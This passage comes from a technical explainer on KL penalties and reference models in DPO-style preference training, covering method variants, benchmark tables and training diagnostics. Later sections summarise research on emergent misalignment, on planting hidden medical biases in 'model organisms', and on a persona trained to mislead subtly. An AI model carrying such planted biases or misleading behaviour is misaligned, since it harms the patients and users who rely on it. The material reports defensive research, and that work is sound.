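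The better Mistral model still didn't beat its reference, which scored 20.55. In another experiment, the original model was trained again with the best DPO-trained Mistral as the reference. It scored 16.75, compared with about 16.25 for the reference, which is too small a difference to count as progress.

### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues instead let the reference follow the policy, a method they call trust-region DPO (TR-DPO). It has two versions. The soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every training step, and the hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps:

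$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\theta$$

They argue that the DPO loss flattens as margins grow, so once a run starts to lower the probability of the responses in the data, the decline is hard to reverse. A hard update sets every margin back to zero. At $\beta=0.1$, this raises the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 2 from 0.012 to 0.05.

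If the reference is updated during training, $\beta$ no longer limits the total distance from the starting model. If a pair reaches a margin of 0.5 between updates at $\beta=0.05$, its log-ratio gap grows by 10 each time. After four periods, the gap from the original model is 40, the same as in a single run with a fixed reference that reached a margin of 2.

The soft update keeps the reference close behind the policy. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the reference trails it by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, or only two-thirds of a step at $\alpha=0.6$, the value used for the Pythia models. Margins then stay close to zero, and every pair keeps roughly its starting weight. How far the model moves from its starting point depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

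Results on the Pythia models varied with size. These are GPT-4's verdicts on 500 prompts per dataset, with ties left out:

| Model | Update | HH: wins / losses against DPO | TL;DR: wins / losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | soft, $\alpha=0.6$ | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.4% / 41.8% |
| 2.8B | hard, $\tau=512$ | 39.8% / 36.8% | 47.4% / 42.0% |
| 6.9B | soft, $\alpha=0.6$ | 35.0% / 40.6% | 40.0% / 47.8% |
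| 6.9B | hard, $\tau=512$ | 39.6% / 37.4% | 49.4% / 41.0% |
| 12B | soft, $\alpha=0.6$ | 40.0% / 36.0% | 43.8% / 45.0% |
| 12B | hard, $\tau=512$ | 39.4% / 34.2% | 42.0% / 45.6% |

The gains were clearer on Llama-3-8B. The base version scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO, 27.3% with $\alpha=0.8$ and 27.7% with $\tau=32$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared DPO and TR-DPO at equal KL from the original model. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and harmlessness. The two methods scored similarly at low KL. At higher KL, DPO's ratings declined, while TR-DPO's held up and reached a higher peak. This suggests that distance from the original model is not harmful in itself.

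*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* reports less favourable results for TR-DPO. In its experiments with a 2B Gemma model on HH, both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO did, and neither performed as well as the paper's own method at the same KL.

### A different strength for each pair

That method, $\varepsilon$-DPO, keeps the reference fixed and adjusts $\beta$ for each pair. It considers two alternatives to the current value, $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$, and estimates what $\Delta_\theta$ would be if training had used them. No extra training is necessary. An approximation to the optimal policy at $\beta/\lambda'$ comes from mixing the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities:

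$$f_{\lambda'}=\lambda' f_\theta+(1-\lambda')f_{\text{ref}},\qquad \lambda'=1+\varepsilon\ \text{ or }\ 1-\varepsilon$$

If $\Delta_\theta$ rises as $\beta$ falls, the pair gets the smaller $\beta$. If $\Delta_\theta$ rises as $\beta$ grows, the pair gets the larger one. If there is no steady trend, the pair's $\beta$ doesn't change. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

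If we ignore the normalisation at each token, the mixture's log-probability difference is $\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\lambda'(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$, which grows with $\lambda'$ exactly when the reward margin is positive. The rule therefore lowers $\beta$ on pairs where the policy has improved on the reference and raises it where the policy has got worse. This matches the paper's measurements, in which pairs that called for a larger $\beta$ had smaller margins on average.

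$\beta$ should therefore also shrink during a typical run. If 75% of margins are positive and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each step multiplies the average $\beta$ by 0.995, and after 400 steps it is about a seventh of its initial value. Some of the method's benefit could come from this gradual weakening of the penalty rather than from treating pairs differently.

An earlier method, $\beta$-DPO, moves in the opposite direction. It sets one value for each batch:

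$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta\big(1+k(\bar h-h_0)\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of $\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ over the batch, $h_0$ is a threshold and $k$ lies between 0 and 1. Batches with larger average gaps get a larger $\beta$, on the view that easy pairs need more restraint. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that the formula can make $\beta$ negative. With $k=0.5$ and an average gap 3 below the threshold, $\beta$ is multiplied by −0.5, and minimising the loss then trains the policy to rank pairs the wrong way round.

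A larger $\beta$ makes the initial push stronger but also makes it fade sooner, which helps explain how two opposite rules can both improve on DPO.

Rho leaves $\beta$ alone and changes how much each pair counts. The method first trains a reward model, which gives each pair a margin $h$, and then multiplies the DPO loss on that pair by

$$w(h)=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}\ \text{ if } h>-\tau,\qquad w(h)=1\ \text{ otherwise}$$

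The coefficient $c$ is above 1 when $|h|$ is small and drops below 1 once $|h|$ passes the threshold $\tau$. The aim is to learn more from subtle preferences and less from obvious ones. The second case is needed because the ratio would explode for large negative $h$.

Some arithmetic suggests that the weights have a slightly different effect. With $c=4$, a pair with $h=1$ has a weight of 1.34, and one with $h=-1$ has a weight of 0.07. An obvious pair, with $h=10$ and $c=0.2$, still has a weight of 0.88. So the weights mainly affect pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response slightly higher than the chosen one. These pairs almost vanish from the loss, while obvious pairs lose very little weight.

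Rho's ablation fits this reading. On TL;DR, DPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 42 to 45 points, depending on the sampling temperature. Adding only the reduction for obvious pairs raised this to 48 to 52, while adding only the changes for subtle pairs raised it to 80 to 83. The full method's net win rate against $\beta$-DPO was 2.2 to 11.3 points.

### Doing without a reference

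*SimPO* drops the reference model altogether. In a form equivalent to the one that Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, give, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\gamma\right)$$

Here $\bar\pi_\theta$ is again the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. The pair's weight falls below half of its maximum once the chosen response's average exceeds the rejected response's by more than $\gamma/\beta$. Premature satisfaction does not occur, because the loss does not use the starting model's probabilities for the pair. Training also needs only one model in memory.

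Removing the reference does not remove all regularisation. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO without the reference terms corresponds to a reward objective with an entropy bonus:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence to a uniform distribution, so the loss still has a reference, under which every string of tokens is equally likely. This reference discourages the policy from becoming too certain, but it contains no information about good language.

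In their Mistral experiment, this plain version scored 12.84, below DPO's 16.25, and its outputs were 3.6 times as long as before training. Its best $\beta$ was 100, which is so large that the weight on a pair nearly vanishes when $\Delta_\theta$ passes 0.05, so training on a pair almost stops soon after the policy ranks it correctly. They also tried using each response's probability without the prompt as the reference, which scored 13.63.

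SimPO differs from that plain version in its length normalisation and target margin, and it performs much better. It scored 3.3 to 6.4 points higher than DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main settings. But it can do worse than DPO on other tasks. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 36.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems after SimPO and 41.8% after DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 53.0% and 55.5%.

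Cho and colleagues propose a different kind of anchor. Let $M_i$ be the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses in pair $i$, and $g$ the gradient of its average over the batch. Their method, geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO), shifts the policy's parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces the average fastest, and measures how much each pair suffers:

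$$\tilde\theta=\theta-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\qquad \Gamma_i=M_i(\theta)-M_i(\tilde\theta)$$

The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Gamma_i-\gamma)$, with $M_i(\tilde\theta)$ held constant. Its gradient has the weight $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Gamma_i)$, so a pair whose ranking is sensitive to small changes in the parameters gets less weight. The anchor is a perturbed copy of the current policy and moves at every step, so the loss doesn't pull the policy back to the model it started from.

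GAPO's weighting seems to help with bad labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, flipped pairs made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. A GAPO step takes about twice as long as a SimPO step, but SimPO still scored lower after a second pass. On Mistral, it reached 33.0% after two passes, while GAPO reached 35.7% after one.

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, goes further and pushes the policy away from its reference. The reference generates a response to each prompt by always picking the most likely token. Whenever the policy still prefers the rejected response to the chosen one, an added penalty lowers the policy's probability of this generated response, in proportion to $-\Delta_\theta$. A forward KL penalty would instead raise the probability of responses that the reference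 tends to give. Sun evaluates the method only on AlpacaEval 2 and notes that some of the penalised responses may be acceptable.

The next table collects length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores on two instruction-tuned models, each beside the DPO score from the same comparison.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | DPO | Mistral-7B | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO, soft update | 43.5 | 40.3 | – | – |
| $\varepsilon$-DPO | 46.4 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 26.8 |
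| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.3 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| GAPO | 47.4 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 26.8 |
| DPO with Sun's penalty | 46.4 | 41.8 | – | – |
| TR-DPO, run by Yuan and colleagues | 46.7 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 |
| SimPO, run by Yuan and colleagues | 46.0 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 35.1 |
| Hybrid-DPO, full recipe | 49.5 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 35.1 |

Plain DPO scored 26.8 on Mistral in the comparisons that reused published figures, but 35.1 when Yuan and colleagues trained it themselves, choosing $\beta$ from 0.01 and 0.1. The higher score is within a point of $\varepsilon$-DPO and GAPO. The data and other settings may differ between the two groups of results, so this doesn't prove that tuning alone would be enough. But a developer who hasn't yet tried a few values of $\beta$ and the learning rate has little reason to start with a more complex method.

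### The same question in reinforcement learning

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, defends a very small KL penalty, though some reinforcement-learning recipes have dropped the penalty altogether. The researchers trained a 1.5B reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following, with a KL weight of 0.0001. They found that the penalty made long training more stable and kept the model's outputs from becoming too uniform early on. They argue that the case for dropping it applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning and so have to move far from their starting point, whereas their model could already write coherent chains of reasoning.

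Even this small penalty came to hinder training. As the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term took up more of the loss and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser whenever validation scores stalled or fell. After the first reset, with the rest of the set-up unchanged, the scores started to improve again. Several later resets coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of samples per prompt, so they are weaker evidence that resetting helps.

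The procedure resembles TR-DPO's hard update, but it solves the opposite problem. An explicit penalty pulls the policy back harder the further it moves from the reference, and resetting the reference removes that pull. In DPO, resetting the reference instead restores each pair's gradient, which shrinks as the pair's margin grows.

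## Does a KL penalty stop unwanted drift from the base model?

A KL penalty can reduce unwanted drift from the base model but can't rule it out. KL measures how much a model's probabilities have changed, but the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. In supervised fine-tuning, a penalty has greatly reduced one dangerous kind of drift, though it also stopped a model from learning some tasks. There is less evidence for DPO, because researchers who include a penalty rarely test what it contributes.

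### What average KL can miss

Suppose on one prompt in ten thousand, the reference model gives a dangerous answer with probability 0.001 and the policy gives it with probability 0.99. The two models are identical on every other prompt. Reverse KL is 6.8 nats on the affected prompt, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0007 nats.

A harmless change of style can produce a far larger average. A second policy might open every response with "Sure!", which the reference does 1% of the time, and then continue exactly as the reference would. A third might always write "don't" where the reference chooses at random between "don't" and "do not". If each response has 20 such choices, the averages compare as follows:

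| Change in the policy | Prompts affected | KL on an affected prompt | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer to a rare prompt | 0.01% | 6.8 | 0.0007 |
| "Sure!" at the start | 100% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Always using contractions | 100% | 13.9 | 13.9 |

A penalty on average KL would treat the contractions as about 20,000 times worse than the dangerous answer.

*How to train your model organism* reports that style changed in real training when the researchers mixed general chat data into DPO. The share of the model's reasoning that used bullet points was 1.5% in the base model, 2.4% after DPO alone and 11.1% after DPO with the chat data. Another language model could also more easily tell the trained model's reasoning from the base model's. Yet the models trained with chat data kept at least as much of their medical accuracy as those trained without it.

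A low KL limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model. If reverse KL is 0.01 nats, a behaviour that appears in one in 10,000 of the reference's responses can appear in at most about one in 270 of the policy's. That rules out a wholesale change but still allows a rare behaviour to become about 38 times as common.

A prompt's rarity matters less during training than in a logged average. The DPO loss is also an average over prompts, but if a rare prompt is in the training data, its preference term and its penalty are divided by the same number, so the balance between them is the same as on any other prompt. A prompt that never appears in training is a harder case. The policy's behaviour on it can change because of what the policy learned from other prompts, and no term in the loss compares the policy with the base model on that prompt.

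### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) combined DPO with an explicit KL penalty to give chat models a new persona, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model wrote the chosen responses with these statements in its prompt. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements, and its answers were the rejected responses.

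They used $\beta=0.1$, a likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 on the chosen responses, and a per-token KL penalty "for stability". The method section doesn't give the penalty's weight, direction or estimator. The appendix on this stage adds only that the code is a modified copy of OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. The paper reports no comparison between runs with and without the penalty.

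After DPO, Maiya and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on its own reflections and on conversations with a copy of itself. They then tested three of the eleven personas on five standard benchmarks. "Flourishing" is a candid persona that puts humanity's wellbeing first. The table shows each model's average score.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
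| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

They conclude that training had little or no effect on capabilities except with the misaligned persona, whose statements tell the model to give subtly misleading answers. The averages support this, but some individual scores changed a lot. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose from 59.5 to about 70 with both benign personas. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to below 48. The standard errors are between 1 and 1.5 points, so neither change looks like noise.

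The KL penalty may have helped preserve the other scores, but these results can't show that it did. Maiya and colleagues suggest another explanation, that they trained small adapters (LoRA) instead of all the model's parameters. The likelihood term and the choice of training data could also have contributed.

The personas changed a great deal. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 character traits by how readily each model chose to express them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The penalty was therefore weak enough to let three different models converge on a similar character. The training was meant to produce this change, but a KL penalty discourages wanted and unwanted changes of character alike.

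### DPO and supervised fine-tuning on planted biases

*How to train your model organism* compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning for training three medical biases into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, recommending low doses for Asian patients, and diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. Among models that had learned the bias, those trained with DPO stayed closer to the base model on a combined measure of knowledge, chat quality and natural output. Most of the difference was in medical accuracy on general questions.

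Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning did not reproduce this advantage. The table shows medical accuracy as a fraction of the base model's, averaged over the training settings that successfully planted the bias. The brackets show how many of the settings did so.

| Bias | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 0.732 (1 of 12) | 0.747 (3 of 12) | 0.850 (2 of 12) |
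| Asian patients | 0.908 (1 of 6) | 0.911 (3 of 6) | 1.000 (5 of 6) |
| Women | 0.841 (3 of 6) | 0.832 (3 of 6) | 0.958 (6 of 6) |

These averages fit the researchers' conclusion that DPO's advantage is not simply a KL effect, but the experiment is too small to establish it. With so few successful models, the 95% intervals are very wide, such as 0.747 ± 0.235 for fine-tuning with KL on young patients. For all three biases, the interval for fine-tuning with KL includes DPO's average, so the data don't rule out that the penalty helps as much as DPO does.

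The penalty also covered very little text. The researchers trained the models to give only the chosen answer option, with no reasoning, and applied the penalty to those response tokens. In the tests, the models reasoned step by step before answering. The penalty constrained this reasoning only indirectly, because the models use the same parameters to produce reasoning and answers. A penalty on full explanations might have preserved more of the base model's behaviour.

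The DPO runs also used learning rates about ten times lower than the fine-tuning runs ($10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$), which by itself tends to keep a model near its starting point. They also included a likelihood term with a weight of 0.5. With $\beta=0.05$ and no likelihood term, 43% of responses in the runs on young patients and 70% in the runs on Asian patients contained no readable answer. With the term, both figures were below 2%. At the higher learning rates, models trained without the term repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. The reference model in the DPO loss was therefore not enough to keep these models coherent.

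None of this tests a KL penalty added to DPO. Researchers could test one by training models on the same pairs at several values of $\lambda$, including zero, with the learning rate and likelihood term fixed. They would then compare medical accuracy between models that show the bias equally often.

The researchers had more success with a method that needs no penalty. After DPO, they averaged the parameters of the trained model and the base model:

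$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-q)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+q\,\theta_{\text{DPO}}$$

For one model biased about young patients, merging with $q=0.8$ left the bias as strong as before, and the bias fell below the required level only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. Lower values of $q$ also brought medical accuracy closer to the base model's. Merged models had the best combined scores across all three biases, although the gain over plain DPO was only 0.003 to 0.012. Merging is easy to try because a developer can test several values of $q$ without retraining.

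### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide better evidence in *RL's Razor* that KL is related to lost abilities. They trained many copies of a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured how much performance each copy had lost on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

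The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the base model to the trained one, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. Other measures, such as the size of the change in the parameters, did not predict forgetting consistently. The KL is also convenient because measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

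Lambert quotes a higher figure from the same work, an $R^2$ of 0.96, but it comes from a toy problem with a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many labellings were fully accurate. For example, one could label every even digit "4", or use whichever even digit the classifier already favoured, which changes the classifier less.

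This freedom let them test the role of KL more directly. They calculated which fully accurate labelling was closest in KL to the original classifier, and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting classifier forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning, so in this toy problem, choosing a low-KL solution reduced forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not use a KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs, so those runs don't show what a penalty does. A penalty can lower KL simply by stopping the model from learning the new task, which would also reduce forgetting. A useful penalty has to produce less forgetting than in an unpenalised model that has learned the task equally well. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer's terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the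 final recipe has no penalty.

The benchmark scores are also averages over many ordinary questions, so a model could keep all its scores and still behave differently on a rare, dangerous prompt. A law about forgetting therefore doesn't show whether low KL makes a model safe.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a kind of drift that directly affects safety. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on such code might suggest self-harm when asked about everyday life.

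Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. One defence added a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for diverging from the starting checkpoint on the training text. Two others mixed in ordinary data equal to 5% of the training set. In one, the original model wrote the answers to the added prompts. In the other, the researchers selected examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did.

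GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage of misaligned answers in the domain of the training data.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Original model's answers added | Selected data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.7 / 54.1 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
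| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.3 / 22.5 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.9 / 52.2 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 0.6 / 17.7 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90% on all four datasets. It also reduced the share of incoherent answers to these questions from between 11% and 23% without a defence to between 0.5% and 2.3%. The judge would not have counted incoherent answers as misaligned, but because there were fewer of them under the penalty, they cannot explain the fall in misalignment. Each figure comes from a single run, but the effect is large and consistent across datasets, and a 32B model showed a similar pattern.

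The second number in each cell measures how well the model learned what was in its training data. Kaczér and colleagues treat a reduction in this learning as a drawback, even though the data here were harmful, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants customers to be able to teach a model something unusual without changing the rest of its behaviour. The penalty removed between 31% and 62% of the intended learning, while the added data removed almost none.

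Training on the original model's own answers amounts to a forward KL penalty on the added prompts. The main difference is that the explicit penalty held the model to its old behaviour on the text it was supposed to learn from, while the added answers did so on other prompts. This may be why the added answers left the intended learning intact. However, they did much less for coherence, since 12% to 17% of general answers were still incoherent.

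The cost to ordinary learning depended on the task. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with three harmless datasets:

| Task | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Algebra with swapped symbols (three levels) | 0 to 1 | 30.0 to 37.7 | 0 to 1 |
| Questions in Faroese | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

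In the second row, the researchers changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. With the penalty, the model learned nothing at any of the three levels. But the penalty helped slightly with Faroese, a language the model had been trained on very little, and runs with other random seeds confirmed this. A model can evidently learn new things under a KL penalty, at least when they don't contradict something it already predicts with confidence.

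The complete failure on swapped symbols is still surprising at a weight of 0.1. Suppose the reference gives the required token a probability of $p$. If training minimises the supervised loss plus a reverse KL penalty at that position, the policy gives the token a probability $q$ that satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{\lambda q}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, this gives $q=0.97$ if $p$ is one in a thousand, and $q=0.69$ even if $p$ is one in a million. The model should therefore have learned many of the required tokens. Training may have been too short, or the code may have scaled the penalty differently from the supervised loss, for example by summing one over tokens and averaging the other.

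A weight of 0.1 would also be much stronger in DPO. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of each target token with a weight of 1, while DPO at $\beta=0.1$ starts with a weight of only 0.05. If the code adds up tokens the same way for both losses, $\lambda$ has to be 0.005 in DPO to give the same initial balance. If a developer copied 0.1 from these experiments, the policy might hardly learn the preferences.

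The protection may not last either. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment spread after only a little training without the penalty. That is a concern for any model that customers or other developers will fine-tune again.

### An anchor also preserves the reference's faults

A KL penalty is lowest when the policy copies the reference exactly, mistakes included, and it can penalise correcting a mistake as much as introducing one. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. Reverse KL on that question is 1.76 nats, the same as if training had lowered the rate from 90% to 10%.

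Correcting a fault takes a larger KL divergence when the reference model rarely gives the right answer. If it does so only once in a thousand tries, raising the rate to 90% takes 5.9 nats. The penalty is therefore largest for corrections where the reference gives the right answer the least probability, and the developer may have collected the preference pairs to fix those cases.

Kaczér and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the original model already being aligned. Their penalty worked well partly because the starting model gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of the general questions. If the starting model had a hidden bias, like the medical models with planted biases, a penalty that keeps the trained model close to it would help preserve that bias through later training.

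Using a better model as the anchor can avoid some inherited faults, but it doesn't prevent side effects. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be cautious with money and other resources. They anchored each model to a frozen copy of itself whose prompt described the cautious character, and minimised the reverse KL to that copy. All four models also became more inclined to favour short-term rewards, an unintended effect that the researchers found through separate tests. The KL to the cautious copy would not have revealed it, because it measures only how closely a model matches its anchor.

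A developer can reduce inherited faults by choosing where the penalty applies. Computing KL only on prompts that the reference model handles well protects its good behaviour without directly opposing corrections elsewhere. The developer must know in advance which behaviour is good, and training on either set of prompts will still affect the other because they share parameters.

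## How can one tell whether a KL-penalised run is going well?

The best evidence is the quality and length of the policy's responses to prompts outside its training data, and how far those responses have moved from the reference. The training log isn't a substitute, because a run can have a low DPO loss, a wide reward margin and a small penalty while its responses get worse. The log is useful for finding the cause once something has gone wrong.

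### What to log

| Quantity | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs, without the penalty | Whether the policy is learning the preferences |
| Penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | How far the policy has moved on the text that the penalty covers |
| Reward margin | How far the odds have shifted between the two responses (divide by $\beta$ for the shift in nats) |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, separately | Whether the margin comes from raising one response or lowering the other |
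| KL on the policy's own samples | How far the policy has moved in use |
| Response length | Whether answers have become longer or shorter |
| Rate of unfinished responses | How often the policy hits the token limit without ending its answer |
| Quality on held-out prompts | Whether the changes are improvements |

The first logged penalty should be zero, apart from rounding, just as the first DPO loss should be 0.693. If the penalty starts well above zero, dropout may still be on. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two identical models give different probabilities. TRL, a widely used training library, disables dropout by default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*.

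One can estimate KL on the policy's own samples by generating a response to each held-out prompt, summing the log-ratios over its tokens and averaging over responses. Sampling has to use a temperature of 1 and keep unlikely tokens, since other settings draw from a different distribution. Song and colleagues used 300 validation prompts for this estimate when comparing DPO with HyPO over five passes. Recording the KL per token is also useful, since the total depends on response length.

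Truncation during training can cause unfinished responses. By default, TRL cuts sequences longer than 1,024 tokens and keeps the start, so a long response loses its end-of-sequence token. If this happens to the chosen response but not the rejected one, the loss only lowers the probability of that token. Average length also understates the problem when many responses hit the limit.

The margin is the easiest number to over-trust. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* gives the training readings for three of its 16 configurations:

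| Learning rate | Steps | $\beta$ | Chosen reward | Margin | Pairs with a positive margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | improved |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | overfitted |
| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | 0.15 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | lost existing abilities |

Across the 16 configurations, a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a good checkpoint. The worst run had the widest reward margin and the highest accuracy. These results come from one 9B model and 161 preference pairs, with no repeated training runs, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the chosen reward can fall somewhat as a model improves. A negative chosen reward is therefore a reason to read the policy's responses but is not enough reason to stop the run.

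Held-out loss doesn't reliably show whether a run is going well. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, a 2.8B Pythia model's win rate and ranking accuracy (the share of pairs it ranked correctly) rose together early in training. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) suggests this happens because ranking accuracy gives weight to responses the model would hardly ever write, and argues for judging models by win rate instead.

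### Four invented runs

The next table uses made-up numbers to show the patterns. All four runs use $\beta=0.1$ and a penalty on dataset text. "Familiar" prompts are held-out prompts of the kind in the training data, and "other" prompts are of different kinds. The starting model's responses to other prompts average 200 tokens, and 1% are unfinished.

| Reading | Healthy | Over-anchored | Displaced | Drifting |
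|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Penalty (nats per token) | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Reward margin | 1.2 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Change in chosen log-probability | +4 | +0.3 | −25 | +3.5 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −8 | −0.5 | −45 | −8.5 |
| Own-sample KL, familiar prompts (nats) | 8 | 0.3 | 30 | 9 |
| Own-sample KL, other prompts (nats) | 6 | 0.2 | 24 | 60 |
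| Length, other prompts (tokens) | 215 | 201 | 330 | 480 |
| Unfinished, other prompts | 1% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| Win rate over starting model, familiar prompts | 62% | 51% | 47% | 61% |
| Win rate over starting model, other prompts | 55% | 50% | 43% | 36% |

In an over-anchored run, the policy has hardly moved from the reference, so the DPO loss is still close to 0.693 and every measure of distance is near zero. This can result from too large a $\lambda$, a very small learning rate or too few steps. To check whether the penalty is responsible, one can repeat the run with $\lambda=0$. If the margin still doesn't grow, the penalty isn't the cause; if it does, $\lambda$ can be cut by a factor of ten.

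The displaced run has the lowest DPO loss and the widest margin of the four, so those two numbers alone are not enough to choose a run. Its chosen responses have lost probability, and the win rates show that this likelihood displacement was harmful. A lower learning rate, an earlier checkpoint or an NLL term on the chosen responses would be sensible to try. Raising $\lambda$ is less direct, since a reverse KL penalty can be small even when the chosen response has lost most of its probability. Rerunning with $\lambda=0$ is also worthwhile, because if the chosen responses then stop losing probability, the code may be adding their mean log-ratio to the loss by mistake.

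Measurements on the dataset can't tell the drifting run from the healthy one, and the two runs give nearly the same results on familiar held-out prompts. They differ only on other prompts, where the drifting run's KL is ten times as high and its answers are long, often unfinished and worse than the starting model's. The most direct remedy is to compute the penalty on samples from a wider range of prompts, or to mix in the starting model's answers to such prompts. A larger $\lambda$ on the dataset text might also help, because the parameters are shared, but the policy would then learn less from the pairs. If the win rate on other prompts had risen, a KL of 60 nats would be a reason to investigate but not a fault in itself.

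### Choosing lambda

Published values are a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$ because its effect depends on how the code computes the penalty. $\beta$ has a standard definition, but Lambert notes that even its best value depends on the model and the data. The following procedure takes more runs than copying a published value, but each step provides information that the others do not.

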